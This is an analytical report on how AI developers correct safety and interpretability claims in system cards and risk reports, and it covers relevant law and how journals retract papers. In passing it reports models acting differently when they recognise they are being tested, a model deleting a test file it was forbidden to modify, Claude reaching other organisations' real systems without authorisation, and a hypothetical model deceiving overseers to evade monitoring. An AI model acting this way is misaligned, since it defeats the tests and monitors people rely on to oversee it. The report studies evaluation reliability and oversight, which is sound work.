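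As support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature are all negative. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with it, which corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, close to a right angle. Two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in absolute value, so the resemblance is probably not chance. But each emotion accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length (0.13² = 0.017). The steering results are much better evidence for the explanation than this similarity.

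Two of the card's many caveats affect how long its claims are likely to last. Anthropic ran the analyses on various early versions of the model, which it mostly identifies only by phrases such as "a previous version". It warns that the behaviours may not fully represent those of the final version. It also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A claim that was correct for the version studied could therefore have been out of date by the time Anthropic published it.

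### Evaluation awareness

A safety argument based on tests needs an estimate of how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for cases where the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being tested, but its words did not.

Anthropic applied the activation verbalizer to simulated audits and found no sign of test awareness in 83.0 per cent of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and awareness in 7.6 per cent, most of it unspoken. Of the conversation branches, 71.3 per cent had no unspoken awareness and about 29 per cent had at least some. These figures are compatible, because if each turn had an independent 7.6 per cent chance of showing awareness, about a third of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. But a safety document that quoted only the 7.6 per cent figure would give a different impression from one that quoted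 the 29 per cent figure.

For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its employees' coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3 per cent. This suggests that the verbalizer does not report awareness indiscriminately, although the company acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations. Anthropic also built a probe for the same property, but it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, so the company chose its four illustrative examples from transcripts that both methods flagged. The percentages come from the verbalizer, so a fault in that method would affect them even if the four examples remained valid.

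Anthropic then tried to reduce the awareness. It derived three directions from pairs of prompts, such as ones in which an agent does or does not realise it is being tested, and suppressed each direction during the audits. Random directions served as a control. Misbehaviour increased moderately, with the largest effect on cooperation with human misuse, but stayed below the rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were tested without suppression.

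The card's safety argument comes closer to depending on this result than on any other interpretability result. It supports the view that the model's good test results are not merely due to it recognising tests. However, the evidence that suppression worked is that the model less often mentioned being tested. If it still recognised tests without saying so, the experiment would understate how much its behaviour depends on recognising them. Anthropic also ran the experiment on an early version of the model, with a slightly different set of scenarios.

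The verbalizer and the autoencoder also disagreed about a case in which the model deleted a test file it was not allowed to modify and never mentioned grading in its text. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a hypothetical grader at about 10 per cent of tokens, but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. The company was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. That guess is reasonable, but it is a problem for Grosse's sketch, which treats the absence of a signal from the features as reassuring. A reviewer could attribute that absence to a limitation of the tool too.

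### The renamed method and later cards

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the activation verbalizer an "activation oracle". It later changed the name because other researchers used that term for a method with a different kind of training. The Mythos Preview card explains the change in its description of methods and warns that the tool can invent details. The card does not include the training procedure, which Anthropic promised to publish later, so nobody could reproduce the tool from the card alone.

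Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) devotes at most five pages to the analysis of internals, in a part headed "Reliability of this alignment assessment". (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) The November card for version 5.2 also has a section on internals, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new placement suggests that Anthropic now uses interpretability mainly to check whether its behavioural tests can be trusted. If so, a revised interpretability claim would usually weaken the inference from good test results to good behaviour elsewhere (an undercutting defeater) rather than contradict a safety conclusion directly.

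### What the changelogs correct

Anthropic adds changelogs to some of its documents after publication. The table classifies the substantive entries in three of these changelogs, from the Mythos Preview card, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Document and changelog date | Correction | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
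| Mythos Preview card, 8 April | Removed a quotation that came from Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong provenance |
| Mythos Preview card, 8 April | Changed the findings of Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of its report | Revised outside evidence |
| Mythos Preview card, 8 April | Distinguished an internal version of a capability index from the public one | Relabelling |
| Alignment Risk Update, 10 April | Stated that a simulated attack had tested one key component of the monitoring system and not all of it | Narrowing |
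| Alignment Risk Update, 10 April | Limited some statements to failures like those seen in Mythos Preview | Narrowing |
| Alignment Risk Update, 10 April | Replaced a reference to one evaluation with "our evaluations" | Changed description of evidence |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 11 June | Corrected the effort setting that gave the best score on a benchmark | Factual error |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 11 June | Corrected the description of one figure's results | Not stated |
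| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 11 June | Rewrote descriptions of safeguards whose behaviour had changed | Change in the system itself |

The remaining entries concern typing errors, model names, credit, spelling, page numbers and formatting. None of the three changelogs identifies a revision to an interpretability claim. One entry might record such a revision, but this is unclear because it lists only a "minor error" in the description of a figure, without the old or new wording.

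The correction about the monitoring system is the most important for a safety argument. If a monitor consists of a filter that selects transcripts and a model that reads them, testing only the model cannot show whether the filter discards the worst transcripts. Anyone who relied on the first version would have thought Anthropic had tested the whole system, and a copy saved on 7 April would not show the change. The changelog describes both the old claim and the new one, though.

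The Eleos entry records that Anthropic changed two sections of the card after an outside group updated its report. Developers could do the same when an interpretability paper cited in a card is revised. But the entry does not list which findings changed, so readers would have to compare two copies of the card to judge whether the change mattered.

All three changelogs date from within three days of publication, when they can catch mistakes that colleagues, partners and early readers notice quickly. The circuit claims described earlier all went at least five months without a serious challenge, so the absence of interpretability corrections in the changelogs is weak evidence that the claims were right. Outsiders would also struggle to challenge the claims, because rerunning the analyses would require the model's activations and Anthropic's features. All of these documents are Anthropic's, so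 they don't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind corrects its cards in the same way.

### The claims in the August 2026 Risk Report

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims, shown here in simplified form.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Known misalignment has a low expected harm |
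| 3 | Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in some contexts has a low expected harm |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient |
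| 8 | The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low |

Claim 3 has four supporting claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. In the system cards, the alignment assessment includes the analysis of internals, so interpretability evidence most likely enters the risk argument through the fourth, claim 3.4. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The verbalizer and the suppression experiments are meant to measure this awareness.

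Some invented numbers show how a revision could affect Claim 3. Suppose that, before the alignment assessment, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the assessment would detect such misalignment 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2 per cent

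Researchers then discover that the suppression experiments had left most of the model's test awareness intact, and they lower the detection rate to 50 per cent. The chance becomes:

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) = 5.3 per cent

The model has not changed, but the estimated risk has more than doubled. Claim 3 would still hold only if 5.3 per cent counts as "very unlikely". The revision would matter much less if the assessment relied mainly on evidence unaffected by test awareness.

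The numbered claims are helpful, but the numbering changes between reports. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) calls the corresponding threat "sabotage", and its Claim 1 concerns prior expectations while Claim 2 concerns the alignment assessment. In the August report, Claim 2 concerns known misalignment, and the alignment assessment is part of Claim 3. The August report's introduction has a section on changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, but none on changed findings. To follow one claim from February to August, a reader has to match the two arguments by content.

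Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company to update its argument between risk reports when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. The company must explain how the new model affects or changes the earlier analysis, and the September card accordingly has a section on updates to the claims and core argument. A revised interpretability claim could appear there, but, any legal duty aside, discovering that an old feature label was wrong would not by itself trigger an update.

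### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to low. The September card attributes the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also attributes it to cybersecurity incidents. Neither mentions a revised interpretability claim.

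On 30 July, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) raised the count to four.

This correction is far more informative than the changelog entries. The first count came from an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which Anthropic ran quickly so that it could disclose the incidents soon. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that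 this first stage flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A reader can therefore see the old claim, the new claim, the cause of the mistake and the check that followed. A correction to an interpretability claim could follow the same pattern. If a deception feature missed a type of lie, for example, the developer could report how it found the gap, search old transcripts with a better detector and publish how many cases the feature missed.

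The August report also disclosed a failure in a safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Any argument that assumed complete coverage during those eleven months was already wrong when Anthropic made it, however well the classifiers performed where they did run. A monitor built on interpretability could fail in the same way, because even a perfectly labelled feature can't detect anything in conversations the monitor doesn't run on.

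### METR's reviews

Outside reviews also record what changed. In early 2026, METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. METR recommended the first review to readers because it covers the report as originally received. Each review has an appendix listing the differences between the two reviews.

Publishing both reviews preserves criticism that a single final review would leave out. Suppose a reviewer objects that a developer has tested a probe only on artificial lies, and the developer adds realistic ones before publication. A reviewer who saw only the final version could correctly find no fault, but someone who read both reviews would learn that the original argument was weaker and that the developer improved it in response to the objection. METR also committed to publishing another review if further changes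 in the public version materially affected its opinion.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which evaluation awareness might have reduced. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. Anthropic had already studied evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 through suppression experiments much like those it later ran on Mythos Preview, but METR still recommended deeper investigation.

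METR wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened during testing, so METR's statement about public use remains correct. But someone reassessing the February conclusion would want to consider the incident, which METR could not have known about at the time.

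METR again published an original and an updated review for the part of the February Risk Report about AI that automates research. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The distinction between a conclusion and the support for it is useful when interpretability claims are revised. If a finding is overturned, the conclusion it supported may remain plausible on other grounds, but the safety case then needs a new argument even if its rating stays the same.

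Of the two reviews of the August report, one was narrower and the other much broader. For the narrower one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but could not check a feature label against the data behind it. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after feedback from the company and said that their conclusions did not change.

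METR had far more access for its work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who compares only the final ratings could easily miss this disagreement.

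Greater access did not let readers see more, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers that evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether a later discovery would undermine that evidence.

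METR also contributed a summary to the November system card for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) noted that its observations dated from 23 September, that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text, and that a more recent assessment drew on much more internal information. It also said that the later assessment calls the version METR had tested "Model 3 Early". Without this, an ordinary reader would have been unlikely to connect the two documents.

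METR has also reviewed other developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Readers can tell from these fixed dates which later findings the assessment could not have considered.

### Following a revised claim through the documents

Suppose Anthropic discovers that activation verbalizers tend to mention graders whenever a model works on code that contains tests. A reader of the Mythos Preview card could quickly find the claims at risk, because Anthropic states which results came from the verbalizer and warns that it may invent details. The case of the deleted test file would lose most of its evidence that the model was aware of a grader. The transcript would still show the deletion, and the autoencoder feature for self-aware rule-breaking would be unaffected.

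The effect on the 7.6 per cent figure would be harder to determine. Anthropic produced it by applying the verbalizer at a particular point just before each reply, and the fault might not occur there. To find out, a researcher would need the verbalizer, the exact version of the model and the transcripts. A careful reader would also want to recheck the Opus 4.6 card, which uses the technique's old name, so a search for "verbalizer" might find nothing.

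In the Risk Report, the alignment assessment supports the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. A reader can identify that claim but would struggle to tell how much of its support came from the verbalizer. The card's section on internals sets no level of evaluation awareness at which Anthropic would change its conclusion. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic reports higher biology scores for Mythos 5.2 than before and decides that they do not cross the threshold, but does not make clear what score would have.

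Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. The August Risk Report is a partial exception, since it divides its argument into numbered claims and gives a likelihood for many of them. But an outsider who learned that the verbalizer was faulty could not recalculate any of those likelihoods, and would have to wait for Anthropic or METR to say whether the rating should change.

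## Legal duties to keep safety documents correct

Most of the corrections described so far were voluntary or followed a company's own policy. The European Union and three US states now also impose legal duties. These rules cover safety documents in general, so their effect on a revised interpretability claim has to be inferred from the wording.

Suppose a developer's system card cites two features of a new model. One, labelled "sarcasm", appears in a passage about the model's writing style. The other, labelled "deception", feeds a monitor, and the card gives the monitor's lack of alerts as a reason to think the model is not working against its overseers. The card's safety argument therefore depends only on the "deception" label. Months after release, the developer finds that both labels are wrong. The "sarcasm" feature responds to any exaggeration, and the "deception" feature responds only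 to lies told by characters in stories.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed documentation duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. A powerful language model is not automatically high-risk, but the duties would affect this developer if it also sold, for example, a hiring tool built on the model. Suppose it sells one that warns recruiters if the "deception" feature fires while the tool is explaining how it ranked an applicant.

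The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the assumptions behind key design choices, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and an assessment of the measures that help people oversee the system and interpret its outputs. Interpretability claims could support several of these entries, although Mahale would accept such a claim for filing only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses produced it.

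The recruiters' warning is an oversight measure, so the wrong label makes part of the documentation false. The documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act, and a false description cannot do that. Article 11 has no exception for minor errors. The better reading is therefore that the developer must correct the entry, even though it could argue that the documentation is still "up to date" because the system has not changed.

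The developer may not have to record that it made a correction. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes to the system over its lifecycle, but not of changes in what the provider believes about the system. The developer could replace the label "deception" with "lies in stories" and keep no record of the old one. Article 18, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page, requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market, but does not specify whether this includes superseded versions. The signed test reports offer some protection, because they are part of the documentation and carry their original dates.

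A stronger duty applies if the mistake means the system itself breaks the rules. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" that a system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, organisations using the system. This duty probably applies here, because the recruiters have been relying on a warning that would almost never appear. If the system also presents a risk as the Act defines it, the developer must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These articles do not require a public correction, since the technical documentation is for authorities, not general readers.

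None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and at 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product legislation. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the hiring tool went on sale in November 2027, correcting the label would not end its exemption, because that changes a document, not the design, but replacing the faulty monitor with a different one might.

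The Omnibus also has the EU's AI Office supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. It can also reopen a case that it closed in return for the company's commitments if it based that decision on incorrect information from the company. A developer that had cited the "deception" monitor to settle an investigation could therefore have the investigation reopened, even if it had believed the label was correct at the time.

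### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The model itself falls under separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, describes one way to comply. Its chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may demonstrate compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

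A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and how the company intends it to behave
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margin
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
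- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safety and security measures in place, including the limitations of the safety measures
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- information about how the model changes the wider risk landscape, for example if its written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

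The required justification makes this report closer to a safety case than a system card is. The company must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
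3. The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially, or will.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments materially weaken the link between the evaluations and real-world behaviour, materially improve evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

A wrong label fits the fifth example best. The "deception" label would probably require an update, but the "sarcasm" label would not. The developer could have removed much of the doubt by listing failure of the "deception" monitor among the conditions in its report, because the first example would then apply too.

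The company must complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. It has to run the full risk assessment again, except for parts that are still appropriate. It must then send the AI Office the new report within five business days of approving the update internally, not of discovering the mistake. The report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed, so a company correcting a wrong label would have to disclose the error there.

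A developer must also update the safety documents for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. In this case, only the developer's knowledge of the model has changed, so if the developer decides that the wrong label is immaterial, the AI Office may not receive the correction under the six-month rule either.

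The Code's record-keeping rule applies whether or not a change is material. Companies must keep an up-to-date description of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after release, and provide it if the AI Office asks. If the "sarcasm" finding came from one of these evaluations, the developer would have to correct it in that description. Companies must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, and these should include any decision that a wrong label did not matter.

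The public might not see these corrections. Companies have to publish a summary of the Model Report and its updates only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore have a corrected report while the system card on the developer's website still describes a working "deception" monitor.

The Code also requires a company's safety margin to account for uncertainties in its risk assessments, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that had to relabel a tenth of the features cited in its last report should therefore leave a larger safety margin in the next.

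### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with fuller duties for those whose annual revenue is above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report.

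SB 53 requires large developers to review their framework at least once a year and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. It has no similar rule for the transparency report, so no provision expressly requires the developer to correct the "deception" label before its next release. However, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation. A commitment in the framework to correct published findings is therefore enforceable.

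SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The claim about the "deception" monitor plausibly concerns how the developer manages that risk, but the "sarcasm" label is unrelated to it.

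A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exemption during the bill's passage and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The exemption would probably cover the original card if the developer had tested the label properly. The exemption may become harder to rely on as evidence grows that plausible labels often fail, because a reasonable developer would know this and check its labels.

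Once the developer knows the label is wrong, repeating the claim in its next system card would not be in good faith. It is less clear whether leaving the old card online is also a violation. SB 53 prohibits a developer from *making* a false statement, but its text does not address a statement that was reasonable when made and later found by the developer to be false, so a cautious developer would correct the card.

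Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risk from using their models internally. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule, with written updates "as appropriate". If the developer uses the same monitor on its own staff's sessions, the failure could belong in such an update, but under that wording the developer can largely decide whether to include it.

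Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A wrong label is not in itself such an incident, but a developer that rechecks its old logs with a better detector might find that the model had deceived it to get around monitoring. That deception would count as an incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer that later learns more about an incident "may" amend its report, but does not have to.

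SB 53 requires developers to keep few records that would help anyone recheck a label. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but developers have no general duty to keep earlier versions of a card or the data behind a finding. The law's whistleblower protections may help more, because they cover employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, who may be the only people who know that a published label is wrong. These employees can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General without retaliation.

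### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A wrong label would therefore probably have much the same consequences in New York as in California.

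New York's RAISE Act differs in two ways that could matter. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so a developer that found an incident in its old logs would have much less time to act. The state's Department of Financial Services also has broad rulemaking power, which it might use to require corrections between releases.

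The final New York law omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts, but Illinois requires them under SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could catch a wrong label that the developer had missed or dismissed as immaterial, but only by examining the evidence behind safety claims as well as the company's procedures. An annual audit could also come nearly a year after the developer discovered the mistake.

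Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive commercial practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

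This test depends on what the developer tells customers. If the developer promises on its sales page that the monitor "detects deception", customers may well choose the product for that reason, and the developer would take a serious risk by leaving the promise online after learning that it is false. The same claim in a technical appendix is less likely to affect a purchase. The "sarcasm" label would matter only if a customer bought the product to detect sarcasm, which is unlikely.

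### When a wrong label is material

For the "deception" label, the three sets of rules with the most detailed provisions lead to different duties.

| Possible duty | EU high-risk rules (hiring tool) | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the document | Yes | If the error materially undermines the justification | No express duty before the next release |
| Tell a regulator | If the system presents a risk | Within five business days of approving an update | "As appropriate", for internal use |
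| Correct the public version | No public version required | If necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No express duty |
| Keep the old version | Unclear | Unclear | Only unredacted information, for five years |

Materiality also has different meanings. The Code's test concerns the justification for accepting a risk, the FTC's concerns customers' choices, and SB 53 does not define the term. If three other reliable monitors would catch the same deception, the justification might hold without the "deception" feature, in which case the Code would not require an update. But if the developer had advertised that particular monitor, the error could still be material under the FTC's test.

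In the invented example from the previous section, a weaker alignment assessment raised the estimated chance of severe hidden misalignment from 2.2 to 5.3 per cent. If the developer's limit was 5 per cent, it would clearly have to update its Model Report. If the limit was 10 per cent, an update still seems to be required, because the original assessment had understated the risk by more than half and the Code lists a materially inaccurate assessment as a ground for updating even when no limit is breached. The developer could dispute this by arguing that its conclusion still held.

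In practice, the developer first judges whether a mistake is material, and outsiders may never learn of that judgement. Small mistakes make this problem harder. Suppose the assessment would originally have detected 80 per cent of severe misalignment, and ten separate relabellings each reduce that figure by 3 percentage points. Each relabelling raises the estimated risk by only about 0.3 points on average, so the developer could reasonably call each one immaterial. Together they more than double the estimated risk. The Code's test applies to the justification as a whole, so it should cover the combined effect, but the Code does not expressly require companies to keep a running total.

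## How publishing, genetics and safety engineering handle revised findings

The law mostly leaves developers to decide whether a changed finding matters and whom to tell. Other fields have dealt with both questions for decades. Journals retract papers, genetic laboratories reclassify DNA variants, and engineers revisit the safety cases of ageing machines. Researchers have measured how well retraction and reclassification work, but much of what engineers know comes from accidents and individual industrial plants.

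### How a journal retracts a paper

Journals retract a paper to warn readers that they can no longer rely on its findings. Many journals follow the advice of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe the purpose of retraction as correcting the literature, not punishing authors, because an honest mistake can make a paper as unreliable as fraud can. The journal's editor makes the final decision on whether to retract.

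Editors can also choose measures milder than retraction. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, editors should issue a correction for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact, and a retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. They can publish an expression of concern if the doubts are credible but the evidence is inconclusive. A review article may also need to be retracted if its conclusions rely on corrected or retracted work.

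An expression of concern would suit many interpretability claims. For example, a developer may suspect that its "deception" feature responds only to fiction but need three months to check. Meanwhile, readers of the system card would want to know about the doubt, even though the developer has nothing to correct yet.

COPE wants retraction notices published "as soon as possible" after the editor is convinced that one is needed. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has identified many problematic papers, said in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that this was too vague and that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the guidelines set no time limit because the time needed to reach a decision varies so much. She was describing the delay before the decision, while Grey wanted to limit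 the delay after it. A journal can't know how long an investigation will take, but it could still promise to publish the result promptly. The EU's Code of Practice for AI takes this approach to updated reports.

Readers of the paper also need to see the notice. Under NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a voluntary American standard, the publisher issues the notice as a separate, free-to-read publication and links the notice and the paper to each other. It stamps "RETRACTED" and the date across the pages of the paper, and sends databases a machine-readable record of the change. Publishers remove the original text only in rare cases, such as when a court orders them to.

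NISO also recommends adding "RETRACTED:" to the start of the paper's title, because titles are copied along with references. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* that the medical database PubMed displayed a banner on retracted papers but didn't change their titles. Once a researcher had saved the reference in citation software, only an easily overlooked field recorded the retraction. Web of Science, another database, changed the title, so the warning remained visible.

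AI developers could easily copy this practice by renaming a feature "WITHDRAWN: deception". The warning would then appear in monitoring logs, internal dashboards and any later document that takes the name from the same list, whereas a changelog at the back of a system card reaches only people who reopen the card.

### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces the use of a paper. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison group. This ratio fell to 0.66 one year after retraction and 0.47 after two years, a total drop of almost two-thirds.

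Articles that still cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4 per cent, acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other passages may have mentioned the paper only in passing, but their readers were still not told that it was unreliable.

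Works that cite a retracted paper mention the retraction much more often when it is famous. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism was partly retracted by most of its authors in 2004 and fully by *The Lancet* in 2010. Suelzer and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the works citing it from 2005 to 2010 mentioned the partial retraction. By 2018, 89 per cent mentioned one retraction or the other.

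Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested whether this pattern is general. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with papers that had received the same number of citations by then. The most cited papers lost the most citations after retraction. They also tended to lose a larger share of their citations, although the differences between some groups were not statistically significant. Memon, West and O'Connor favour the explanation that people pass on news that seems relevant to those around them. If few of a researcher's colleagues have heard of a finding, the researcher has little reason to tell them it was wrong.

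This is discouraging for feature labels, since few people have heard of any particular one. Interpretability researchers would notice if somebody refuted the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects, but they would probably miss a correction to one feature label in a 250-page system card. The developer would have to send the correction to the people who had relied on the label.

Separate records of the same retraction can also be inconsistent. *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) found that four major sources together listed 49,924 publications as retracted in April 2023, with discrepancies for more than one in five. A developer that describes the same feature in a system card, a risk report and a monitoring manual could easily end up with three different versions. A single register that all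 three documents refer to would avoid this.

Nearly all of these figures predate NISO's recommendations. They show why the recommendations were needed, but not whether they work.

### Reviews that relied on retracted trials

A safety case is more like a medical review than an ordinary paper, because its conclusion depends on many pieces of evidence. Reviewers usually combine the results of clinical trials with a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average. If one trial is retracted, they have to recalculate the average.

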